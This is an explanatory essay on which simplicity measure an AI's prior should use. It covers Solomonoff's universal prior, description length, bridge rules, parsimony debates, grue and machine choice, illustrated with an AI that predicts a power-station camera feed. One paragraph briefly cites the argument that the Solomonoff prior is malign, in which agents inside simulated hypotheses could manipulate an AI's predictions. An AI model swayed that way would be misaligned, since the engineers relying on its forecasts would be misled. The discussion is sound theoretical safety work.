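# Which notion of simplicity an AI's world-model should prefer, and why it matters for safety

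## Priors, programs and an AI that predicts its own inputs

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Every system that learns from data has to favour some hypotheses in advance, because the data alone can't rule out all but one. A long tradition in science and philosophy, usually called Occam's razor, holds that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. To build that preference into an AI, its designers must first decide what should be simple. Simplicity over observations ranks a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the AI's sensory data. Simplicity over laws ranks it by the length of a description of the world's physical laws and starting conditions, and uses a separate rule to locate the AI in that world. The two rankings can favour different hypotheses about what kind of world the AI is in, and therefore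 about what it should expect to happen next.

Suppose an AI has one camera, pointed at the control panel of a power station. The camera turns each image into bits, and a computer adds them to a growing file. The AI's only task is to give a probability for each next bit. Engineers act on these predictions, so if the AI expects a pressure gauge to pass the red line within ten minutes, they shut the reactor down. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) uses much the same set-up, with a robot whose camera signal goes into a growing binary file, and treats the bit string as the only observation. No bit is labelled "gauge" or "reactor", so the AI can arrive at such things only as parts of a hypothesis about where the bits come from.

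### Updating on evidence

For example, one pixel of the image might show a warning lamp, recorded as 1 when lit and 0 when dark. The AI considers two hypotheses, A, that the lamp is always lit, and B, that it flickers at random and is lit half the time. Its prior is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the first five bits are all 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. This is 1 for A and 1/32 for B (1/2 for each of the five bits, multiplied together). Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1. The products are 0.1 and about 0.028, so the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is about 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B.

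The AI predicts the sixth bit by averaging the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. This gives another 1 a probability of 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this weighted average the Bayes mixture and point out that good prediction does not require identifying the true hypothesis.

Under another hypothesis, C, the lamp is lit for exactly five frames and then stays dark. C also gives the five 1s a likelihood of 1, so updating multiplies the probabilities of A and C by the same number and leaves their prior odds unchanged. A sixth 1 would refute C, but not the hypothesis that the lamp goes dark after six frames, or after six million. More generally, Hutter notes that for every model one can construct another that matches it on all past data and differs from it at some later date.

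Philosophers of science call such cases contrastive underdetermination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates from the holist problem of finding the faulty assumption when a prediction fails. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) disputes the thesis that evidence always leaves theories underdetermined. It argues that the thesis rests on "an impoverished account of induction" and gives no good reason to think scientists agree on theories because of social factors. That may well be right about mature science, but it does not help with the lamp, where something other than fit with the five frames has to separate A from C. In a Bayesian treatment, the prior separates them.

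A prior cannot give infinitely many hypotheses equal probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and equal shares would each be zero. At most a hundred hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. So if hypotheses are listed from shortest to longest, any prior must give very little probability to each sufficiently long one. This is a weak form of Occam's razor, because it does not determine how fast the probabilities fall and allows a prior to favour hypotheses a million bits long over much shorter ones, as long as the probabilities eventually decline.

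### Description length and the universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating computer programs as hypotheses and measuring their simplicity by their length. His proposal relies on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other when its input includes a description of that machine. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal in this sense.

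The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, so their description length is small. The random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself, which takes about 3,300 bits. The exact value of K(x) depends on U, but switching between two given universal machines changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

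The universal prior, also due to Solomonoff, gives a probability to every string of bits that the AI might see. In the notation of Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, it is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with one term for each program p such that U(p) = x∗

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and U(p) = x∗ means that U, running p, prints a string that begins with x. The sum covers only minimal programs, those with no surplus bits at the end, so that padding does not count as a new program. The chance that ℓ fair coin flips produce a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the probability that U prints a string that begins with x when its input bits are fair coin flips. The AI predicts that a 1 follows x with probability M(x1)/M(x).

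Two programs might both have reproduced the camera's file so far, one 300 bits long and the other 310. Their weights are 2^(−300) and 2^(−310), so the shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two candidates, the AI would give the shorter one a probability of about 99.9%. But a large enough group of longer programs can offset this preference, since 1,024 different programs of 310 bits have the same total weight as one program of 300 bits.

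The prior can also assign weights to probability distributions instead of single programs. A distribution ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and the AI averages over all distributions that a machine can approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two forms agree up to a constant factor, even though M adds up only deterministic programs, because a mixture of deterministic worlds can behave just like a world with chance in it.

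### What the universal prior guarantees

The case for the universal prior M as an ideal of prediction rests largely on a property called dominance. For every computable predictor ν, there is a fixed fraction c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x. Troiani and Murfet give the fraction explicitly. If a machine's code takes 100 bits, then c is 2^(−100), which is tiny but does not shrink as x gets longer.

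Dominance limits how much worse a mixture can predict than any predictor within it. A predictor's loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and certainty in the right answer gives a loss of zero. The total loss over a stream is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole stream. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this to show that a mixture's total loss can exceed that of any predictor within it by at most a constant, which depends only on that predictor's weight. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−100), the constant is 100 bits on any stream, however long it is.

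If a computable process generates the stream, the AI's total prediction error is limited. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, when the process is deterministic, the probabilities the AI gives to the wrong bit, summed over all frames, total at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the whole stream. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693 however long the camera runs, so the AI can give the wrong bit a probability of one half or more on at most 1,386 frames. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives the corresponding result for processes that involve chance. There, the total expected error, measured as the squared distance between predicted and true probabilities, is at most proportional to the length of the true program.

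This limit is remarkably small for a camera that produces millions of bits a second, but it applies to the sum of the errors, not to when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that such totals don't determine how good any particular prediction will be. The AI at the power station could stay well within its limit of 693 and still go wrong on exactly the frames where the gauge nears the red line, which the engineers need to decide whether to shut the reactor down.

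It is also debatable how much of this success is due to simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that it comes from dominance, which requires only a positive weight on every hypothesis, not a preference for short programs. Hutter had earlier given a reason to favour short programs in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. He showed that any other set of weights that a short program can compute lowers the error bound by at most a constant compared with the weights 2^(−K). These positions are compatible because the guarantee of eventual success holds for a very wide class of priors. The choice of simplicity measure determines how long success takes and what the AI believes before then, and an AI that informs decisions is always in that earlier period.

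No computer can calculate M exactly. A program belongs in the sum only if it eventually prints x, and one that hasn't done so yet may still do so later. Turing proved that no general procedure can answer questions of this sort. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs side by side and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever one of them prints x, but we can never tell how much is still missing. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such quantities. As Sterkenburg explains, a later estimate of a prediction may be no closer to the truth than an earlier one.

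A cleverer method would not remove the difficulty, because no computable predictor succeeds on every computable stream. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a stream by appending, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The stream is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. The universal prior is therefore an ideal rather than a design that could be built. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is also uncomputable. It uses a version of the prior to forecast the observations and rewards that would follow from each possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

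### Laws, starting conditions and the bridge rule

A program that prints the camera's file need not contain anything like physics. If it does, it has to do more than run a universe. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the point for human observers: the hypothesis has to include a description of the universe and also of one's location in time and space. Hutter writes this as two programs. One generates the whole history of a world, and the other takes that history as input and extracts the observations of a single observer. The first program consists of the laws by which the world changes and the conditions from which it starts. The second is the bridge rule, which fixes where in the world the AI is and how the state of the world there becomes bits in a file. The total length is then

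L(hypothesis) = L(laws) + L(starting conditions) + L(bridge rule)

and Hutter's advice is to choose, among hypotheses that match all the observations so far, the one with the smallest total.

Hutter guesses that a program for known physics, the standard model of particles together with gravity, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or about 16,000 bits. The pointer, the part of the bridge rule that picks out one location or observer, is much shorter. He allows 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among eight planets and 33 bits for one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, not counting a description of how a camera turns light into data. He calls such penalties tiny beside the differences in predictive power between theories. The 111 bits are a small share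 of the program, but they lower its prior by a factor of about 10^33, and a rival hypothesis that made the same predictions without needing the pointer would gain by that factor.

There are good reasons to count the bridge rule in some way. Hutter describes a world that consists of the binary numbers written one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program generates it, and every finite string occurs in it somewhere, including a complete record of our universe. If only laws and starting conditions counted, this world would be preferred to any physical theory. But it is useless for prediction without the position of the record, and stating the position takes as many bits as writing out the record. The bridge rule also matters when comparing the old astronomical systems. A model with the Earth at the centre has the simpler bridge rule, because astronomers observe from the Earth.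 A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra change of coordinates, so on Hutter's rule it is preferred only if its simpler motions (and better accuracy) save more bits than the change of coordinates adds.

But extra bits in the pointer are an odd reason to consider a theory of the world less likely. The laws and the starting conditions would be the same if the camera hung in a different power station, or if there were a thousand times as many stars among which to find the Sun. Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight, whether it helps to describe gravity or the position of the camera. Simplicity over laws leaves out the bridge rule, so it needs some other account of how likely the AI is to be in one place rather than another.

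The choice affects which hypotheses the AI takes seriously. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which argues that agents inside some hypotheses could manipulate the predictions, lists four programs that all predict what a person will type next. One simulates the typist and the immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from the beginning of time. The last simulates an entirely different universe in which ours is simulated for some reason, and outputs what the typist does in that inner simulation. The prior penalizes programs for length but not for running time, and these four divide their length very differently among laws, starting conditions and bridge rule. For the AI at the power station, the corresponding programs may agree on every bit so far and differ on the next one, and how much it trusts each of them depends on which of the three lengths its prior counts.

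## What makes a scientific theory simple

Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about how to measure simplicity long before AI researchers had to choose a measure. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, divides the argument into three questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why that should affect what we believe, and how much weight it should carry against other considerations. Simple theories are pleasant to work with, but Sober is puzzled by how simplicity could also be a guide to truth. For an AI, the first two questions go together, because its designers have reason to build in a measure of simplicity only if hypotheses that score well on it tend to predict well.

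### Entities, kinds, laws and parameters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns how much the theory takes to exist. Parsimony can count individual things or kinds of thing. A trillion electrons are a trillion things but only one kind of thing, and most philosophers who appeal to Occam's razor are counting kinds. Statisticians usually count adjustable parameters, the numbers in an equation that are set by fitting it to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three.

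A theory can be simple in one respect and complex in another. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from its predicted path, they proposed an unseen planet, Neptune. This added an entity but left Newton's laws unchanged. Changing the law of gravity instead would have avoided the extra planet but made the law longer.

The number of things in a theory also depends on how we count them. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, compares a theory that treats a gas as a continuous fluid with one that treats it as about 10^24 molecules. The fluid is one thing if we count whole gases, but we can divide it into infinitely many parts, and if we count those, the molecular theory has fewer things. Counting kinds requires deciding which differences matter, for instance whether carbon-12 and carbon-14 are one kind of atom or two. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer would count only fundamental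 entities and leave out whatever they make up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant object that scientists do not choose theories this way.

### Many worlds, or a single experience

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the system's parts. The Schrödinger equation determines how the wavefunction changes. If a physicist measures an electron that could be in either of two places, the equation gives a wavefunction that contains both results, each seen by a different version of the physicist. Textbooks therefore add a second law, called collapse, which picks one result at random and removes the rest. In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed dropping this second law. In his many-worlds view, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.

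Everett's many-worlds theory may be the most extravagant theory in physics by number of entities, but it has no more kinds of entity than its rivals, because the other branches contain the same particles and fields as ours. Its laws are shorter by one rule, since it omits the collapse rule. It also has fewer parameters than theories that treat collapse as a physical process, which need new constants for how often collapse happens and over what distance. Schaffer's count includes its one wavefunction but not the branches. The saving in laws is disputed, because the textbook collapse rule also gives the probability of each result, and Everett's followers need another source for those probabilities. If they have to add a rule for which branch an observer should expect, it looks more like part of the bridge rule than a law of physics, and simplicity over laws would not count it.

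A larger world can be simpler than a smaller one. The physicist Don Page (2008) illustrates this with an example from arithmetic in *Does God So Love the Multiverse?*. He defines in one sentence a set of whole numbers for which a standard estimate of how many primes lie below each number falls short by a record proportion. The set probably has around 10^154 members, each more than a thousand binary digits long, and nobody knows the exact value of any of them. Since 10^154 is about 2^512, specifying a typical member takes some 512 bits on top of the definition. If each number stood for a universe, a world containing the whole set would have a much shorter description than a world containing only one typical member.

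Page still requires that a good theory not make our observations too rare among all those in the larger world it describes. He illustrates the trade-off between simplicity and likelihood with three theories. The first specifies exactly what we observe, so its likelihood is 1, but its prior is one in ten million. The second has a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 0.01. The third is so simple that it has nearly all the prior probability, but it allows so many observations that ours has a likelihood of one in ten million. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the second theory about a hundred times the weight of either of the others, so its posterior probability is 98%.

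Extreme solipsism, the view that only one's present experience exists, with no past, other people or external world, is a theory of the first type. No theory could have fewer entities or kinds of entity, and it fits the evidence perfectly. Page nevertheless considers it highly complex, because with no world to produce the experience, every detail has to be listed separately. Whether he is right depends on how much detail the experience contains. If known physics takes about 16,000 bits, as Hutter guesses, an experience of 1,000 bits would take fewer bits to write out than to derive from physics. The argument is much stronger for an AI with a long camera file, because each new frame lengthens the list, while the laws stay the same length however many regular frames they account for.

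An AI that preferred theories with fewer entities would thus reject many worlds and accept solipsism, which is a good reason not to give it that rule. Entity counts also may not be evidence at all when observation cannot decide between the theories. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four accounts of why parsimony works in empirical science. He finds that none of them extends naturally to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, or to nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers.

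### The penalty on flexible models

One justification of Occam's razor needs no initial preference for simple theories. Two models of a coin illustrate this. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, it has an unknown chance c of landing heads, and every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. The first model gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. The second gives a sequence with h heads a probability equal to the average of c^h(1 − c)^(10 − h) over all values of c, which is h!(10 − h)!/11!.

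| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Ratio of likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | 1.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for an unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for an unknown bias |

The flexible model can always match the fair coin by setting c to one half. But under Bayes' theorem, its score is its average fit over all values of c, and after five heads most of those values fit badly. The model scores lower because it could also have accommodated sequences that did not occur.

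The physicist Harold Jeffreys had put the preference for simplicity into the prior instead. He gave a law a prior of 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the order and degree of its equation and the sizes of its coefficients. Karl Popper replied that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so the claim that a law is linear cannot be more probable than the claim that it is parabolic. The usual answer is to compare lines only with parabolas in which that coefficient is not zero. The coin models overlap too, but removing the single value one half from a continuous range does not change the calculation.

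The weak point of the averaging argument is its assumption that all values of c are equally likely. Suppose we knew that c lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The second model would still have one adjustable parameter, but after five heads in ten tosses the ratio in favour of the fair coin would drop from 2.7 to about 1.07. So the penalty depends on how widely a model spreads probability over possible results, and whoever chooses the prior over c decides that. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* begins with a uniform prior as the most conservative choice, then argues that the natural prior is not uniform in the parameters.

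### Simplicity as an aid to prediction

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave simplicity a more modest role in 1994, drawing on the work of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A curve with many parameters can fit the errors in the measurements, matching the existing points better than a straight line does but predicting the next point worse. Akaike's criterion corrects for this by scoring a model at log L − k, where L is the likelihood of its best-fitting version and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The rival Bayesian information criterion subtracts (k/2) log n instead of k, where n is the number of data points.

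The two criteria can favor different models. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, setting its probability of heads to 0.6 raises log L by about 2.0 compared with a fair coin. Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 for the extra parameter, so the biased coin still scores higher, but the Bayesian criterion subtracts 2.3, which puts the fair coin ahead. Forster and Sober see no conflict, because the first criterion is meant to find accurate predictions and the second to find the model most likely to be true.

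Accurate prediction is what the engineers at the power station want. But Norton objects that Akaike's result depends on strong background assumptions that have nothing to do with simplicity, and that statisticians read simplicity into the formula afterwards. One of these assumptions is that new data come from the same process as the old. This excludes the case of the warning lamp, which stays lit forever under hypothesis A and goes dark after five frames under hypothesis C. Neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter, and both fit the first five frames perfectly, so they get the same score under both criteria. The averaging argument cannot separate them either.

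### Probability over what explains

Huemer's own proposal, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, starts from the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives should have equal probability when we have no reason to prefer one. But we can divide up the alternatives in more than one way. Sue drives 100 miles and takes between one and two hours. The chance that she took less than an hour and a half is one in two if all durations are equally probable, but two in three if all average speeds between 50 and 100 miles an hour are equally probable.

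He breaks the tie by asking which quantity explains the other. Sue's journey takes as long as it does because of her speed, so we should spread probability evenly over speeds, which gives an answer of two in three. In general, we should assign equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, parts than wholes, and earlier events than later ones.

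The rule makes a large difference to what the AI learns about the lamp. If we give every possible sequence of bits the same probability, the next bit has a probability of one half of being 1 whatever came before, and the AI never learns anything. If we instead assume that a physical process gives the lamp some fixed chance of being lit in each frame, we can spread probability evenly over the values of that chance. After i frames, all lit, the probability that the next will be lit is (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is 6/7 after five frames and 99% after 98. The second calculation is the right one by his rule, because the chance explains the sequence and not the other way around.

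This is why the proposal spreads probability evenly over the laws behind sensory streams instead of over the streams themselves. If every stream were equally probable, the past would carry no information about the future. Spreading probability over laws makes regular streams more probable without any further assumption or any measure of length. For example, five 1s in a row get a prior probability of 1/6, compared with 1/60 for a particular sequence of three 1s and two 0s.

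The argument supports attaching the prior to laws, but it gives no reason to think short laws are more probable than long ones. It also doesn't directly refute the universal prior, which spreads probability over programs, since programs at least generate the data stream. Someone who wants to measure the simplicity of laws instead would have to add that physical events explain what a camera records, while a program that happens to print the same record may not explain it.

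The proposal also requires that laws govern events, and so come before them in the order of explanation. Followers of David Hume hold that laws only summarise the patterns in events. On that view the events come first, so the rule again spreads probability evenly over sequences of events, which makes it impossible to learn from experience. Huemer counts this against the Humean view, though a Humean could equally count it against the rule.

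Strictly deterministic laws are another difficulty, because a chance of exactly 1 is a single point in a continuous range, so its prior is zero and no evidence can raise it. He considers setting aside half the prior for determinism, divided equally between "always lit" and "never lit". The hypothesis that the lamp is always lit then reaches a probability of 98% after 97 lit frames. But after a single lit frame, the probability that the next will be lit is already 83%, which he calls scarcely believable. Another problem is that scientists keep discovering more basic levels, as when they found that atoms have parts. Somebody would have to list the basic alternatives for an AI before it had learned any physics.

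These calculations exclude hypothesis C because they assume the same chance in every frame. Huemer says at the outset that he is considering only inferences with ordinary predicates, so the results depend partly on the choice of predicates.

### Norton's case against universal rules

Norton argues that all these attempts fail because they look for a rule that holds everywhere. He imagines a single line of left and right footprints on a beach. One two-legged bird could have made them, or two one-legged birds, one hopping behind the other. We infer the single bird, which is also the simpler explanation. Further along, the sand is covered in criss-crossing tracks. A single bird would again be the simplest explanation, but most of us would infer a flock. We make both inferences because we know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. In his view, "simplicity" is shorthand for such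 background facts, which differ from one subject to the next, so the word has no single meaning that could support a general rule.

If Norton is right, the universal prior is a mistake because it aims to be a rule for every subject, and designers should instead give an AI facts about reactors, cameras and lamps. This is sensible for the lamp, because an engineer who knows how warning lamps work has good reason to dismiss hypothesis C. But the background facts need inductive support of their own, and Norton leaves the large-scale structure of that support to another book. His view is also less helpful for hypotheses about what sort of world contains the camera, because every observation of birds or lamps comes from inside that world, whatever it is.

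### Grue and the choice of machine

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" concerns the predicates that Huemer set aside. In the version in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), an emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The two sentences are equally short. Grue seems more complicated because its definition mentions observation. But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed, green if not) would define green as grue if observed and bleen if not, so they would find green more complicated.

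The same thing happens with programs. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let G be a machine that runs the same programs but reverses every bit it prints after the fifth. G is also universal, because a program can reverse those bits in advance. Suppose that on U the shortest program for A, the lamp that stays lit, takes 100 bits, and the shortest for C, the lamp that goes dark after five frames, takes 120. On G these lengths are swapped. If A and C are the only hypotheses, then after seeing five 1s, an AI that uses U gives odds of about a million to one that the lamp will stay lit, while an AI that uses G gives the same odds that it will go dark.

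The standard reply is that changing the machine changes every description length by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that for computable, deterministic streams, the number of prediction errors also changes by at most a constant. The AI that uses G will see the lamp still lit in the sixth frame, discard C, and soon predict as well as the other AI.

Sterkenburg explains that how reassuring this is depends on the order of our choices. If we fix two machines and then let the file grow, the difference per bit shrinks towards zero. But if we fix the file first, we can choose a machine that makes the difference as large as we like. A third machine might reverse its output after six million frames instead of five. An AI that used it could predict well for six million frames and then get the next one wrong with great confidence.

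Neth examines a stronger form of the reply. The universal priors of any two machines agree on which events have zero probability, and by a well-known theorem the predictions of two such priors almost certainly converge as data accumulate, so the choice of machine would matter only at first. But the theorem applies to the exact priors, which no computer can calculate. Defenders of the universal prior also commonly say that a real system can use a computable approximation, yet Neth argues that two such approximations do not always converge, however much data they receive. The two defences therefore do not work together, because the choice of machine can matter indefinitely for the approximations a real system would have to use.

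### Whether any prior fails to be simple

The convergence results at most limit the harm done by a bad choice of machine, and do not show that preferring simple hypotheses is a good idea. Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior does not justify this preference either, since its long-run success comes from dominance. He supports this with a theorem about how to construct the priors. Fair coin flips as input give each program the weight 2^(−length), but a very broad range of other input distributions produces exactly the same family of priors without linking a program's probability to its length.

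He thinks advice to approximate the universal prior is no more useful to a designer. For any computable method of prediction, we can find a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation, so the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Giving simpler hypotheses more weight doesn't narrow the choice, because every predictor favours short descriptions in some code.

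*The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes this last point precise for finite sets of hypotheses. Every prior that gives each hypothesis some probability is within a factor of two of an Occam prior for some prefix-free code. An Occam prior weights each hypothesis by 2^(−length), where the length is that of its code word, and a code is prefix-free if no code word is the beginning of another. The standard construction gives each hypothesis a code word whose length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its prior, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one bit, so 2^(−length) is never more than the prior and always more than half of it. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and a basic theorem of coding theory guarantees that a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the code words have 1 and 4 bits and the weights are 1/2 and 1/16. The construction works equally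 well if the hypothesis given 0.9 is that the lamp goes dark after five frames.

So we can infer almost nothing about an AI's predictions from its preference for simple hypotheses until we know the code used to describe them. *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* (Fortuin, 2026) similarly concludes that statisticians have no practical way to define simplicity except relative to a prior belief or a system of representation. *The Wrong Razor* proposes choosing the weakest correct hypothesis instead of the shortest, where the weakest is the one that leaves the most further commitments open. But the coding result does not rule out preferring short descriptions in a code fixed beforehand and for independent reasons.

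Fixing the code beforehand has one benefit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a result from learning theory that relies on short descriptions being few. There are only 1,024 code words of 10 bits. A hypothesis that is wrong about a tenth of all frames has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of passing 100 independent tests, so the chance that any such hypothesis among the 1,024 passes is below 3%. With code words of 100 bits there are about 10^30 hypotheses, and the same tests give no such guarantee. This is a sound reason to distrust long hypotheses that fit the data. However, any 1,024 hypotheses chosen in advance would get the same guarantee, even if they were all grue-like, and it covers only new frames drawn in the same way as the tests.

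### Whether physics supplies the language

The obvious way out is to find a reason other than habit to prefer one language, and physics might supply one. A physical version of machine G would need a counter to track when to start reversing bits, and U would not. A speaker of G's language can describe U as the machine with the extra step, but G would still need the counter. On this approach, the right language is the one whose basic operations are easiest to implement physically.

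How simple a theory seems can depend on the language used to state it. Norton recalls that general relativity was notorious for its difficulty when it became famous in 1919. By 1973, a standard textbook described it as the simplest of theories and Newton's as complicated, because the textbook used a geometric language that suits Einstein's theory. That language may well be the better one, but the example is only limited encouragement for AI, because physicists developed the language after they had the theory and an AI needs its measure of simplicity beforehand.

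The designers could supply the language themselves, since they already know a great deal of physics. But Page mentions David Deutsch's objection that what counts as simple depends on background knowledge, which itself depends on the laws of physics. A language taken from our physics would give worlds like ours short descriptions. This seems reasonable when the AI is predicting a pressure gauge, but it is much harder to defend when the AI is comparing our world with one with different laws, where the easiest machine to build might be G.

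## Measuring simplicity over the sensory stream

One way to measure simplicity over observations is to score each hypothesis by the length of the whole program that prints the agent's sensory stream, counting the laws, starting conditions and bridge rule together. The AI then doesn't need to decide which kinds of world are simple. If the agent also acts, the program reads each action as input and prints the observation that follows.

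### One length for the whole program

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, writes the score of the best hypothesis for a file x as

Km(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) such that U(p) = x∗

This differs slightly from K(x), which requires the program to print x and stop. Here the output only has to begin with x. If the warning lamp has been lit for a million frames, a program that stops there has to contain the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. A program that prints 1s forever doesn't need the number, so it is shorter, and it also predicts that the lamp will stay lit.

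The shortest program that predicts a dark frame after n lit ones counts the n frames and then switches the lamp off. The universal prior therefore gives a dark frame after n lit ones a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is roughly 1/n, but some large numbers have very short descriptions. If 2^30 takes 10 bits to describe and a typical number of that size takes 30, the AI considers darkness about a million times as likely at frame 2^30 as at an ordinary frame nearby, even though nothing about the lamp makes that frame special.

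The best argument for this measure is that the camera's file is the AI's only evidence, and the engineers rely only on the AI's predictions. For that purpose, two programs that will always print the same file are interchangeable, even if one describes quantum fields and the other describes particles steered by a hidden wave. The designers don't need a theory of what exists or have to decide whether to count things, kinds or laws. The limit on total error also holds, provided a computable process produces the file.

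Counting the bridge rule also penalizes extravagant theories. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls lack of predictive power the fatal flaw of multiverse theories and adopts Hutter's combined length as the remedy.

### Carlsmith's assessment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case for the universal prior, which he calls the universal distribution, attractive but far from conclusive. His favourite argument assumes only that the process behind our observations is computable, meaning that we could predict what we will see next by following a finite series of steps. Any universal machine can carry out those steps given the right program. We don't know which program that is, so we give every finite program some probability and discard those that contradict the data, which ensures that the right one survives.

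This argument supports much less than the universal prior. It works for any prior that gives every program some probability, and Carlsmith points out that randomly redistributing the probabilities among the programs wouldn't weaken it. People who use the universal prior in practice assume weights of 2^(−length) and a machine that resembles a familiar programming language, and both choices need further justification. Carlsmith's main complaint is that enthusiasts jump from a vague feeling that simple theories are more probable to this particular formula.

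Carlsmith is also wary of guarantees that hold "up to a finite constant", because a finite constant can still be too large relative to the evidence we actually get. Somebody who takes in ten megabytes a second for thirty years receives about 8 × 10^16 bits, but Carlsmith sees no clear way to estimate how many bits a poor choice of machine might add to the constant.

It is also unclear how to apply the measure to a person, whose experience doesn't arrive as 0s and 1s. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists this question. The difficulty mostly disappears for an AI with a digital camera, because the camera's files are already strings of bits.

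The assumption that the world is computable is harder to set aside. A world that contained a copy of the universal prior would be as uncomputable as the prior, and it could use the copy to falsify every prediction, much as Putnam's stream falsifies those of a computable predictor. The guarantee therefore holds only if the predictor is not part of the world it predicts. We could use the prior only for the probability we give to computable worlds, but then we would have no method for the rest. Carlsmith adds, fairly, that many of these problems also affect every other account of priors.

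### Müller's "law without law"

Carlsmith treats the universal prior as a possible tool for prediction. The physicist Markus Müller takes it to be the one fundamental law of nature. In *Law without law*, an observer is always in some state x, a finite string of bits that encodes everything the observer remembers and currently perceives, consciously or not. The next state is x with one more bit a at the end, and the chance of each bit is

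P(a|x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

The division makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Under M itself, they add up to less than 1 because some programs print x and then nothing more.

The theory assumes no matter, space or physical laws. Its probabilities are objective chances, not beliefs. For example, an insect about to walk off the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it is too simple to expect anything. The choice of the machine U is arbitrary, so Müller counts as predictions only the statements that hold for every universal machine.

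Part of the motivation comes from cases where all the physical facts seem to leave a question open. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it after death. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a computer running a simulation later, and that this is all there is to know. Müller thinks the question does have an answer, and that it depends only on the patient's present state.

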